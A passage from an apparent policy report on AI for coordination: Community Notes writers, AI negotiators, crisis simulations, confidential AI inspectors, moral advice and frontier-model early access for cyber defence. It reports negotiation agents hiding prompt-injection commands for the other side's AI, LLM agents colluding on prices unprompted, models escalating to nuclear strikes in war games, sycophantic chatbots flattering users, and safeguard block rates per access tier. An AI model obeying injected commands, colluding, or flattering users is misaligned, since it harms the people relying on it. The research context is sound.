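Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes mainly with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all found the AI notes more helpful on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. But X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm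 penalises notes with fewer ratings.

AI writers have since become faster. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that X's staff built, called the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes X showed. On posts where it and somebody else both proposed notes, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, although other changes at X may have contributed. Notes still come late for a platform where posts spread within minutes. Even in the largest and fastest feed of posts available to AI writers, half the posts were already more than three hours old.

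Raters complained most often that an AI note wasn't needed, and some notes did correct obvious jokes. A subtler problem is that X trains the Community Writer on what raters have found helpful, which rewards approval rather than truth. A note that repeats a mistake both sides share might therefore be shown, although one that only flatters one side won't be.

Soon after the launch, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the visible Community Notes on X each day, according to an analysis in Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Raters would probably reject an openly partisan note, but they would find it much harder to notice if the AI writers corrected one party's falsehoods more often than the other's, because each note could be accurate and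 neutral.

Community Notes is still encouraging evidence that AI can help societies agree on facts. It worked quickly because X already had a rule for deciding which notes to accept, but few governments have such a rule for AI proposals.

### AI agents that bargain for people

Negotiators can often make both sides better off by trading one issue for another. Suppose two countries are negotiating when a treaty will start and how strict its inspections will be. Country A values getting its way on the date at 70 points and on inspections at 30, while Country B values them the other way around.

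| Agreement | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each wins the issue it values more | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| A wins on the date and they split inspections | 85 | 35 | 120 |

The total is higher in the last row than in the first, but B would have been better off with the even split. So a higher total doesn't show that AI has helped everyone.

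In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues describe a tournament they ran, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by people from many countries. Warm agents reached more deals and created more value. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. Some entrants also used prompt injection, a threat human negotiators don't face, by hiding commands in messages so that the other side's AI would obey them.

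Other experiments suggest that people with stronger models get better deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that when AI agents traded consumer goods, weaker agents got worse deals for their users. In 2026, Anthropic reported on *Project Deal*, an office experiment in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In the main market, the models made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions in which some employees had a weaker model, and those employees did worse but didn't seem to notice.

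That makes unequal access worrying, because a small country whose older model negotiated a poor treaty might be quite pleased with it, whereas a company that loses money usually finds out. A mediator that both sides share, like the Habermas Machine, avoids this problem because neither side has the better model, but it gives both sides a reason to try to manipulate the mediator.

### Crisis simulations

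*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models acted as governments in a crisis. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, often through arms races, and a few simulations ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through safety training.

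Better models have not removed the problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to make a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it had a deadline. Models released since then might behave differently.

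These results are weak evidence about how an AI adviser would affect a real leader. The models were playing rulers in a game where nobody could die, and a model that plays a reckless ruler convincingly may still give a cautious minister cautious advice. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) ran the same kind of simulation as Rivera's team and greatly reduced escalation with two changes that any user could make.

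That is only partly reassuring, since a small change in the other direction might make the advice more warlike. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that some models recommended force much more readily than others. A defence ministry that changes AI suppliers could therefore unintentionally change the advice it gets on war.

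A better test would randomly give some teams of experienced officials an AI adviser, have all the teams play the same crisis, and compare how often teams with and without an adviser fought. It should also vary whether the rival team has an AI adviser, since good advice to one side might only make that side bolder.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

In a Forethought podcast, the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss AI arms inspectors that would keep each side's secrets. For a treaty that limits AI training, inspection might work like this:

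1. The two governments choose an AI inspector and test it together.
2. Each records a digital fingerprint of the software, so that neither can secretly replace it.
3. The inspector runs on sealed computers inside a laboratory and reads its code and training records.
4. It gives one of three answers: "compliant", "not compliant" or "cannot tell".
5. The computers erase everything else.

Limiting each report to one of three answers protects the secrets, because the choice conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information. Twelve monthly reports would reveal no more than about 19 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary computer text and far less than a human inspector could remember after one visit.

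Researchers have demonstrated some of the parts. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues used small metal cubes to test a neutron-based method for checking whether two nuclear warheads match without revealing their design. The non-profit OpenMined has also run a trial with Anthropic and a British government institute that tests AI models. Sealed hardware let the institute run its test on a model without the institute or Anthropic seeing what the other had supplied.

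The partners in these trials wanted them to work. A government that wanted to cheat could give an AI inspector false records, hide commands in the records, a tactic some entrants used in the negotiation tournament, or train its AI in a building the inspector never entered. An AI inspector would need help from older methods, such as satellite photographs of data centres and records of chip sales. If all this worked, it could provide the verified agreement that the simplest race models leave out.

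Tools that help people cooperate can also help them conspire. Suppose two laboratories would each slow down if the other did, but neither wants to say so first. A confidential AI go-between could ask both and reveal their answers only if both said yes. Two generals who were each considering a coup could use the same service to avoid one of their greatest dangers, approaching the wrong person.

AI systems can collude without being asked to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) told AI agents to set prices that would earn high long-run profits. The agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Each agent was doing what its principal wanted, but in a real market customers would have paid higher prices.

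Governments could require AI mediators to publish any agreement they arrange while keeping the negotiations secret. Laboratories that agreed to slow down could easily accept this, because they would want others to know about the agreement and perhaps join it. Price-fixers and plotters could not accept the rule, but they might evade it by using an open-weight model.

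## AI help with moral reflection

If an AI mediator had helped an assembly of eighteenth-century slave owners write a statement they all endorsed, the statement would still have defended slavery. To avoid mistakes like this, people need help with moral reflection itself, which means working out what they ought to want.

The AI transition makes such help more urgent because it raises questions few people have thought about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill, a moral philosopher, imagined a society in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings, and said he had no clue what a good version of it would look like.

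### Why moral help is hard to train and check

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and developers reward the successful attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, that this works only for skills that developers care enough about to train and whose results they can verify. Developers have no comparable way to check answers to moral questions or the conceptual research that worried Carlsmith.

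Developers could ask people to rate a model's moral answers. In a comment on MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), Wei Dai objected that it may be easier for AI to game human judgement than to make real progress.

Experts can't supply an agreed set of answers either. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works on AI safety, explained why in a discussion below Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Derek Parfit spent decades on a book meant to settle the main questions of ethics, but very few philosophers accepted its conclusions. Thornley thinks this was mainly because people start from different basic intuitions, which no argument can shift. In population ethics, which asks how many people there should be and how well off they should be, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some unpleasant implication.

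People may also struggle to recognise a moral adviser that is better than any human. A Forethought podcast raised the worry that if people reject moral conclusions for seeming weird, they may lock in something mediocre. The idea that slaves had the same rights as their owners once seemed weird to many respectable people. But many weird ideas are wrong, so developers can't solve the problem by accepting them all.

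AI already helps with the parts of philosophy that people can check. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill in 2026, MacAskill used ChatGPT Pro to formalise mathematical parts of a theory that were beyond his training. A mathematician can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but that doesn't settle whether the premises are true.

### How helpful AI could make moral judgement worse

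Dai fears that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. To show how quickly people could face moral questions they aren't ready to answer, he imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. The player would have to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether it matters if they save it first with no plan to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Refusing to switch anything off is also risky, because it could waste resources that might have done more good.

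In December 2025, Dai raised the possibility that AI might instead speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists often have to wait for the results of experiments and philosophers don't. AI could certainly produce philosophical arguments quickly. But scientists also use experiments to find out when they are wrong, and philosophers would still lack that check.

Dai also fears that AI systems might corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An assistant might give someone so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might also offer them new pleasures they can't resist or, at their request, produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

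An assistant could produce bad arguments without intending to deceive, simply by looking for ones its user finds convincing. Suppose that 1% of the arguments it considers are sound, and that the user would accept 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. Then only about 15% of the arguments that convince the user will be sound. This is the problem of false alarms again, except that nobody finds out later which arguments were wrong.

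One reader replied to Dai that gut feelings protect people from clever arguments. If a theory of society requires killing a class of people, the feeling that this is wrong is a good reason to reject the theory. Dai answered that people formed their instincts in a narrow range of situations, so instincts are a poor guide to cases like the game. He later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other. This seems sensible, but it gives people little guidance when both are unreliable.

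Other people's AI might also deliberately corrupt someone's values. Dai thinks that people with simple goals they are certain of would have an advantage over people with complicated values and doubts, because they can tell their AI assistants exactly what to protect and promote. An assistant to someone with doubts has to leave room for that person to change their mind while keeping others from manipulating them into it.

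### Dai's list of ways it could go well

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai listed five ways in which people could still get the important philosophical questions right:

1. People answer the questions first and build the answers into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and build that understanding into AI.
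3. AI learns to do philosophy from people, or simulates people doing it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before settling space, and people take as long as they need to reflect.
5. AI systems accept correction from their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their assistants protect them and their share of the universe's resources until they have done so.

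The first looks hopeless if AI arrives within years, because philosophers agree on so little now. Dai thinks even the second could take several decades. If AI learns philosophy from people, as in the third, it may learn their mistakes too.

The fifth is closest to the hope that intent-aligned AI will help. It depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, because thoughtful users have to keep their share of influence while others compete for it. It also requires enough such users, and assistants that don't corrupt those users' values in the meantime.

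### Assistants that map the arguments

Thornley is more optimistic than Dai about waiting for AI. Thornley thinks developers should, and probably will, build corrigible assistants, which let people correct them and don't try to act on philosophical views of their own. People could ask such an assistant a moral question, and it would list all the possible views, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of such a list, and later philosophers can't fully trust the results.

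Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, that buying cheap chicken does this, and that it is fine to buy cheap chicken. These three beliefs can't all be true. An assistant could point this out and explain what follows from giving up each one. The person would still have to choose which to give up, but they would be aware of the conflict.

Dai replied that the map might be too large to use. If every argument has three serious replies, ten rounds produce 88,572 replies in total. Someone who spent ten minutes on each would need more than seven years of full-time work to read them. The assistant therefore has to leave some out, and deciding which objections are serious takes philosophical judgement. An assistant without official views could still steer its users by choosing what to leave out.

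Dai also pointed out that philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions. He expects many people to be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions for them, especially if new technologies keep raising urgent questions. Even so, a good map would be much better than what most politicians have now, and two assistants from different developers could check each other for omissions. Thornley seems right that such assistants would speed up philosophy, but Dai's objection makes it doubtful that they would leave the choice entirely to people.

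In the discussion of his own essay, MacAskill relied more on preparation than on any particular type of assistant. He suggested training AI to work on these problems months earlier than companies otherwise would, and making sure people use it for them. He said leaders would also need to care about the results, and warned against extremely partisan AI advisers that reinforce their users' existing beliefs. Dai asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the results.

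Will Aldred, another commenter, described a bolder option: handing these questions to AI completely. In its favour, the people who will actually make the decisions are far from the best human philosophers, so AI could do better than they would without being perfect. Dai replied that AI systems might give very different answers to different people, and wondered what Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy.

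### The long reflection

The fourth item on Dai's list is usually called the long reflection. It is a period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, thinks carefully about what to do with the future before making irreversible choices. Ord gave the idea a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). People could go on living normally, and AI could help them think, but nobody would settle other star systems or remake human nature until the thinking was done.

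That takes restraint from everyone. If one country launches settlement probes while the others deliberate, it may own much of the galaxy by the time they reach a conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021, partly because preventing such moves would take something like a powerful world government. Such a government might also stop people from reaching conclusions it disliked, or never declare the reflection over. A ban on a few irreversible acts would take less power to enforce than a general halt to technology, so this objection would apply less to it.

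MacAskill and Dai disagree about how much a short pause would achieve. MacAskill, who favours pausing when AI reaches about human level, thinks that extending a pause from six months to a year is worth at least as much as extending it from one decade to two. He argues that research usually brings quick gains at first, and that even a short pause would stop events from taking people by surprise.

Dai replied that several problems may all need solutions, and then the later years of a pause can matter more. He gave a formula as an example. If x is the length of the pause in years,

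**chance of solving one problem = 1 − 1 ÷ 2^(1 + x/10)**

and the chance of solving four separate problems is that number to the fourth power.

| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem to solve, the second decade helps half as much as the first, but with four it helps slightly more. In Dai's formula, extending the pause from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four by only about one percentage point. The gain is this small largely because Dai assumes that progress takes decades, and MacAskill could answer that AI would do decades of work in months.

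AI may not do all the work of moral reflection. Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". A man who has treated his daughters as inferior to his sons may understand the case against it in an afternoon but take ten years to become someone who no longer does it. If moral progress depends on changes like that, better arguments alone won't speed it up much.

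### An adviser that uses your own principles

Individuals could use AI to help them reflect without waiting for the rest of humanity. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed software that advises people according to their own moral principles. They modelled it on the "ideal observer" of moral theory, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no personal stake and is always consistent.

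Someone might tell the adviser that they care about animal welfare and workers' pay, and which matters more to them. When they want to buy a coat, the adviser would gather information about the manufacturers and recommend the coat that best fits those principles. People often act against their own principles because they are tired, biased or short of information, and the adviser would not have these limitations. It also would not need an agreed test of right answers, because it would only have to be faithful to what the user has told it.

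One objection to AI that advises people according to their own principles is that it would entrench those principles. A man who thinks that women should obey their husbands would get consistent advice on running his household that way. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) objected that users would mostly choose their values at the start and then accept the results. They proposed a Socratic assistant that asks questions, points out weak reasoning and helps users make up their own minds. This gives users more chance to improve their principles, but it also gives the assistant more influence over users.

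### Experiments with moral advice

People already rate moral advice from AI highly. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column, and asked 900 Americans to rate the model's answers and Appiah's. The participants found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings show that the advice was persuasive and well written, but they can't show that it was better, because the dilemmas had no agreed right answers.

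Moral advice also changes people's judgements, even when it is arbitrary. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for and sometimes against. They then showed 767 Americans one of its answers each and asked them to judge a case of this kind. Participants tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, though about 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

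Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a different inconsistency in newer models. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a friend's crime and when asked whether to keep quiet about it. People in the study did not show this bias. The models also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

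Later models may well give more consistent advice. This would make a model more useful to each person, but if millions of people used it, it would also push them all in the same direction. Its mistakes would be harder to notice because its answers would not contradict each other.

### Sycophancy and apologies

Many people ask chatbots who was in the wrong in a quarrel with a partner, friend or colleague. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 models and human readers answered such questions. The models approved of the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

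The researchers then tested how this approval affects people. In one experiment, about 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic version or one more willing to disagree. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When other participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, the differences were larger, about 62% and 28%.

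These results compare two chatbots with each other, not with talking to nobody. They also measure people's intentions just after the conversation, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. But the effect came from one short exchange, while many people consult the same assistant every day. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use that chatbot again.

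Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and thought they were unbiased, but considered the disagreeing ones very biased.

This makes it less likely that competition will supply honest advisers. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Users complained because the flattery was obvious. The milder flattery in these experiments is more likely to persist, since people mistook it for fairness.

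### Whether a sycophantic system is intent-aligned

Whether sycophancy counts as misalignment depends on what "wants" means in the definition of intent alignment. A sycophantic chatbot is well aligned if "wants" means whatever the user will approve of at the end of the conversation, but not if it means what the user would want after thinking it over, because few people would choose to lose a friend for a pleasant conversation.

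The experiments suggest that many users don't get what they want even at the time. Someone who asks whether they were in the wrong usually wants to know, and Rathje's participants were pleased with the flattering chatbots' answers because they believed the chatbots were impartial. A simple test is whether users would still want the reply after learning that the system had chosen it to please them, and most of the participants would probably have said no.

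Some users would want flattery even if they knew they were getting it. A grieving widow may ask a chatbot to tell her that she did all she could, knowing that it will agree, and an intent-aligned system could reasonably comfort her. A prime minister might want the same comfort about a failing war. If he knew he was being flattered and preferred it, the flattery would also be consistent with intent alignment. It would count as misaligned only under a more idealised reading of "wants", which requires someone to decide what he would want if he were wiser.

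Developers could avoid some of that by letting users decide in advance. On a calm day, a person could tell an assistant to disagree with them whenever they are angry and probably wrong, and the assistant could hold them to that instruction later. This respects users' considered wishes without making the developer a moral authority, but it helps only people who already suspect their judgement may fail.

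## Early access to frontier AI for cyber and biological defence

Computer security requires much less moral reflection. Almost everyone agrees that a hospital's software should keep intruders out, and engineers can test whether a fix works. If AI can help with any of the remaining problems in time, it should be able to help with this one.

AI companies are trying to strengthen cyber and biological defence through early access, which means giving chosen defenders or public bodies a frontier model before its general release, sometimes months before, or a version with fewer restrictions. The company picks the recipients, sometimes together with its government, and may give them credits to pay for using the model. Restrictions matter because a model that refuses anything resembling hacking will also refuse to help a hospital's security team test its own network.

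A head start protects people only if four things happen before attackers get a similar model:

1. The model finds a flaw.
2. Somebody confirms that the flaw is real and reports it to the software's maintainers.
3. The maintainers write and release a repair, called a patch.
4. The people who run the software install the patch.

The last step, installing the fix, is easy to forget. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, where many computers still lacked the patch.

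### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it withheld the model from the public and gave it to defenders. The model had found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the recipients were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

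In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of these organisations work in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme in which its weaker models refused fewer requests from vetted security teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a small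 group that tests power grids, flight systems and the like, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

The tiers differ greatly in what they let users do. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 make 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations under each tier's safeguards, and another 50 under the safeguards for users outside the programme. Outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. So most approved defenders still can't use the model to rehearse a full attack on their own systems.

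OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as designed to refuse fewer high-risk requests. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure.

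Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the announcement came days after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber capabilities.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

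Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic as saying the true total may be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 partners supplied data and that there have been just over 9,300 patches so far. That is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws, although one patch can repair several flaws.

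The open-source figures are more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's early numbers in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
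| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Most candidates never reached a maintainer. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings by hand, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real. But Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings from this review, partly for lack of capacity. It sent them another 3,225 without outside review.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason is much weaker now than it was in May.

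Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%, but only about 2% of the rest. A low overall patch rate therefore somewhat overstates the danger, since maintainers can reasonably leave trivial flaws unpatched for months.

Organisations repair flaws much faster in code they own. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses that used Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These organisations have paid engineers and don't need anyone else's permission to change the code.

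Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks Glasswing has achieved little. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September, although the dashboard's total is 629. Over the same two months, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity blames this rise on delay, because the longer a report waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. That makes Glasswing less useful, but it also means some flaws Anthropic lists as unrepaired may no longer exist.

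Garrity also found evidence that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start for defenders would also result in few attacks, so we can't tell from this number whether he is right.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found the data suspicious, and he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. The ledger partly addresses this objection. It lists a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the details Anthropic publishes match what it recorded at the time.

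A contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, suggests that AI can write patches as well as find flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A task cost about $152 on average, and the systems took about 45 minutes to submit a patch.

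The contest left out most of what slows repairs down. Its organisers could test a patch automatically, but a volunteer maintainer has to read it, check whether it breaks anything and take responsibility for it. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme aims to reduce that work. TestingCatalog reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits remove duplicates, assess each flaw's severity and help write patches before maintainers see the result. More than 30 open-source projects have joined.

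Anthropic has taken the opposite approach with an opt-in scanner for open-source projects, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of its 34 published reports by November, according to Garrity. They rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but a maintainer who gets three bad reports for every good one may soon stop reading them.

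### The pace of attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software work. In late 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it had cut that estimate to between four and five months, and the newest models were exceeding the trend.

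The institute also tests models on simulated company networks. One simulation requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. The improvement could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap this large more than a third of the time. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the results are a better guide to how a model would fare against a neglected office network than against a bank.

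Attackers who can't get a restricted model may use an open-weight one instead. The institute estimates that two leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. The estimate covers only those two models and a particular set of tasks. A government that stole a frontier model would not have to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

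Ordinary commercial models are catching up with restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on the company's test of simulated cyber operations, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Once a public model is as capable as a restricted one, defenders' advantage depends less on who has access and more on the public model's safeguards, which attackers will keep trying to get round.

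### What a head start is worth

Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems in every fixed period, which we can call the half-life. Then

**share still unrepaired = 0.5^(lead ÷ half-life)**

With a half-life of 30 days, the number of unrepaired systems halves five times during a five-month lead, leaving about 3% unrepaired. With a half-life of 120 days, 42% remain unrepaired.

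| Lead over attackers | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 60 days | Half fixed every 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 35% | 59% |
| 4 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 months | 3% | 18% | 42% |
| 7 months | 1% | 9% | 30% |

Of 10,000 hospitals, 300 would be vulnerable at 3% and 4,200 at 42%. Faster repair usually helps more than a longer lead. A defender with a half-life of 120 days would need to extend a five-month lead to about 20 months to get down to 3%.

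The first row shows what happens to an organisation that gets access two months after the others. The partners that Anthropic added in June were in roughly this position, and organisations still waiting for access were worse off.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough estimate of the half-life of unpatched flaws in open-source software. On 22 May, 1,499 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch. Over the next 164 days, maintainers released 532 patches. Even if all of these fixed flaws from the May group, 65% of that group remained unpatched, which implies a half-life of about 260 days. At that rate, 67% of flaws would still be unpatched after a five-month lead. The real rate may be better, because Anthropic misses some patches and some reports were duplicates or false alarms. But the estimate leaves out the further time that hospitals, banks and other users need to install the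 patches.

The formula is also too favourable to defenders, because it assumes the last systems are as easy to fix as the first. The last ones are often old machines that nobody maintains. Releasing a patch can even endanger these machines, because attackers can learn from it that a flaw exists.

In the simple model of attack and defence, where both sides search for the same ten flaws, defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. Glasswing has given defenders an enormous advantage in finding flaws, but a much smaller one in repairing them. Early access would help defenders sooner if companies spent more of their credits and engineers' time on patches. Anthropic has started to do this with a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, which it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

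### Biological defence

Companies have begun to offer early access to biologists as well. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2, which scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, up from 79.1% for the previous version. Such a protein might be a starting point for a drug against a new virus. AI could also help scientists design vaccines, interpret test results from hospitals and screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

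Designing a vaccine is already quick. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the sequence's publication and the authorisation. The rest of the time went mostly on manufacturing doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

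AI might shorten parts of vaccine development by predicting which candidates will fail or by helping to plan trials. Still, a five-month lead might not be enough to get one vaccine through its trials, even if it would let a software company fix nearly all the flaws in its software. Early access would therefore help most if scientists used it before an outbreak, for example to develop prototype vaccines for each virus family, while governments paid for factories and standing trial networks. Masks and cleaner indoor air would protect people from many diseases, and they depend more on money than on better AI.

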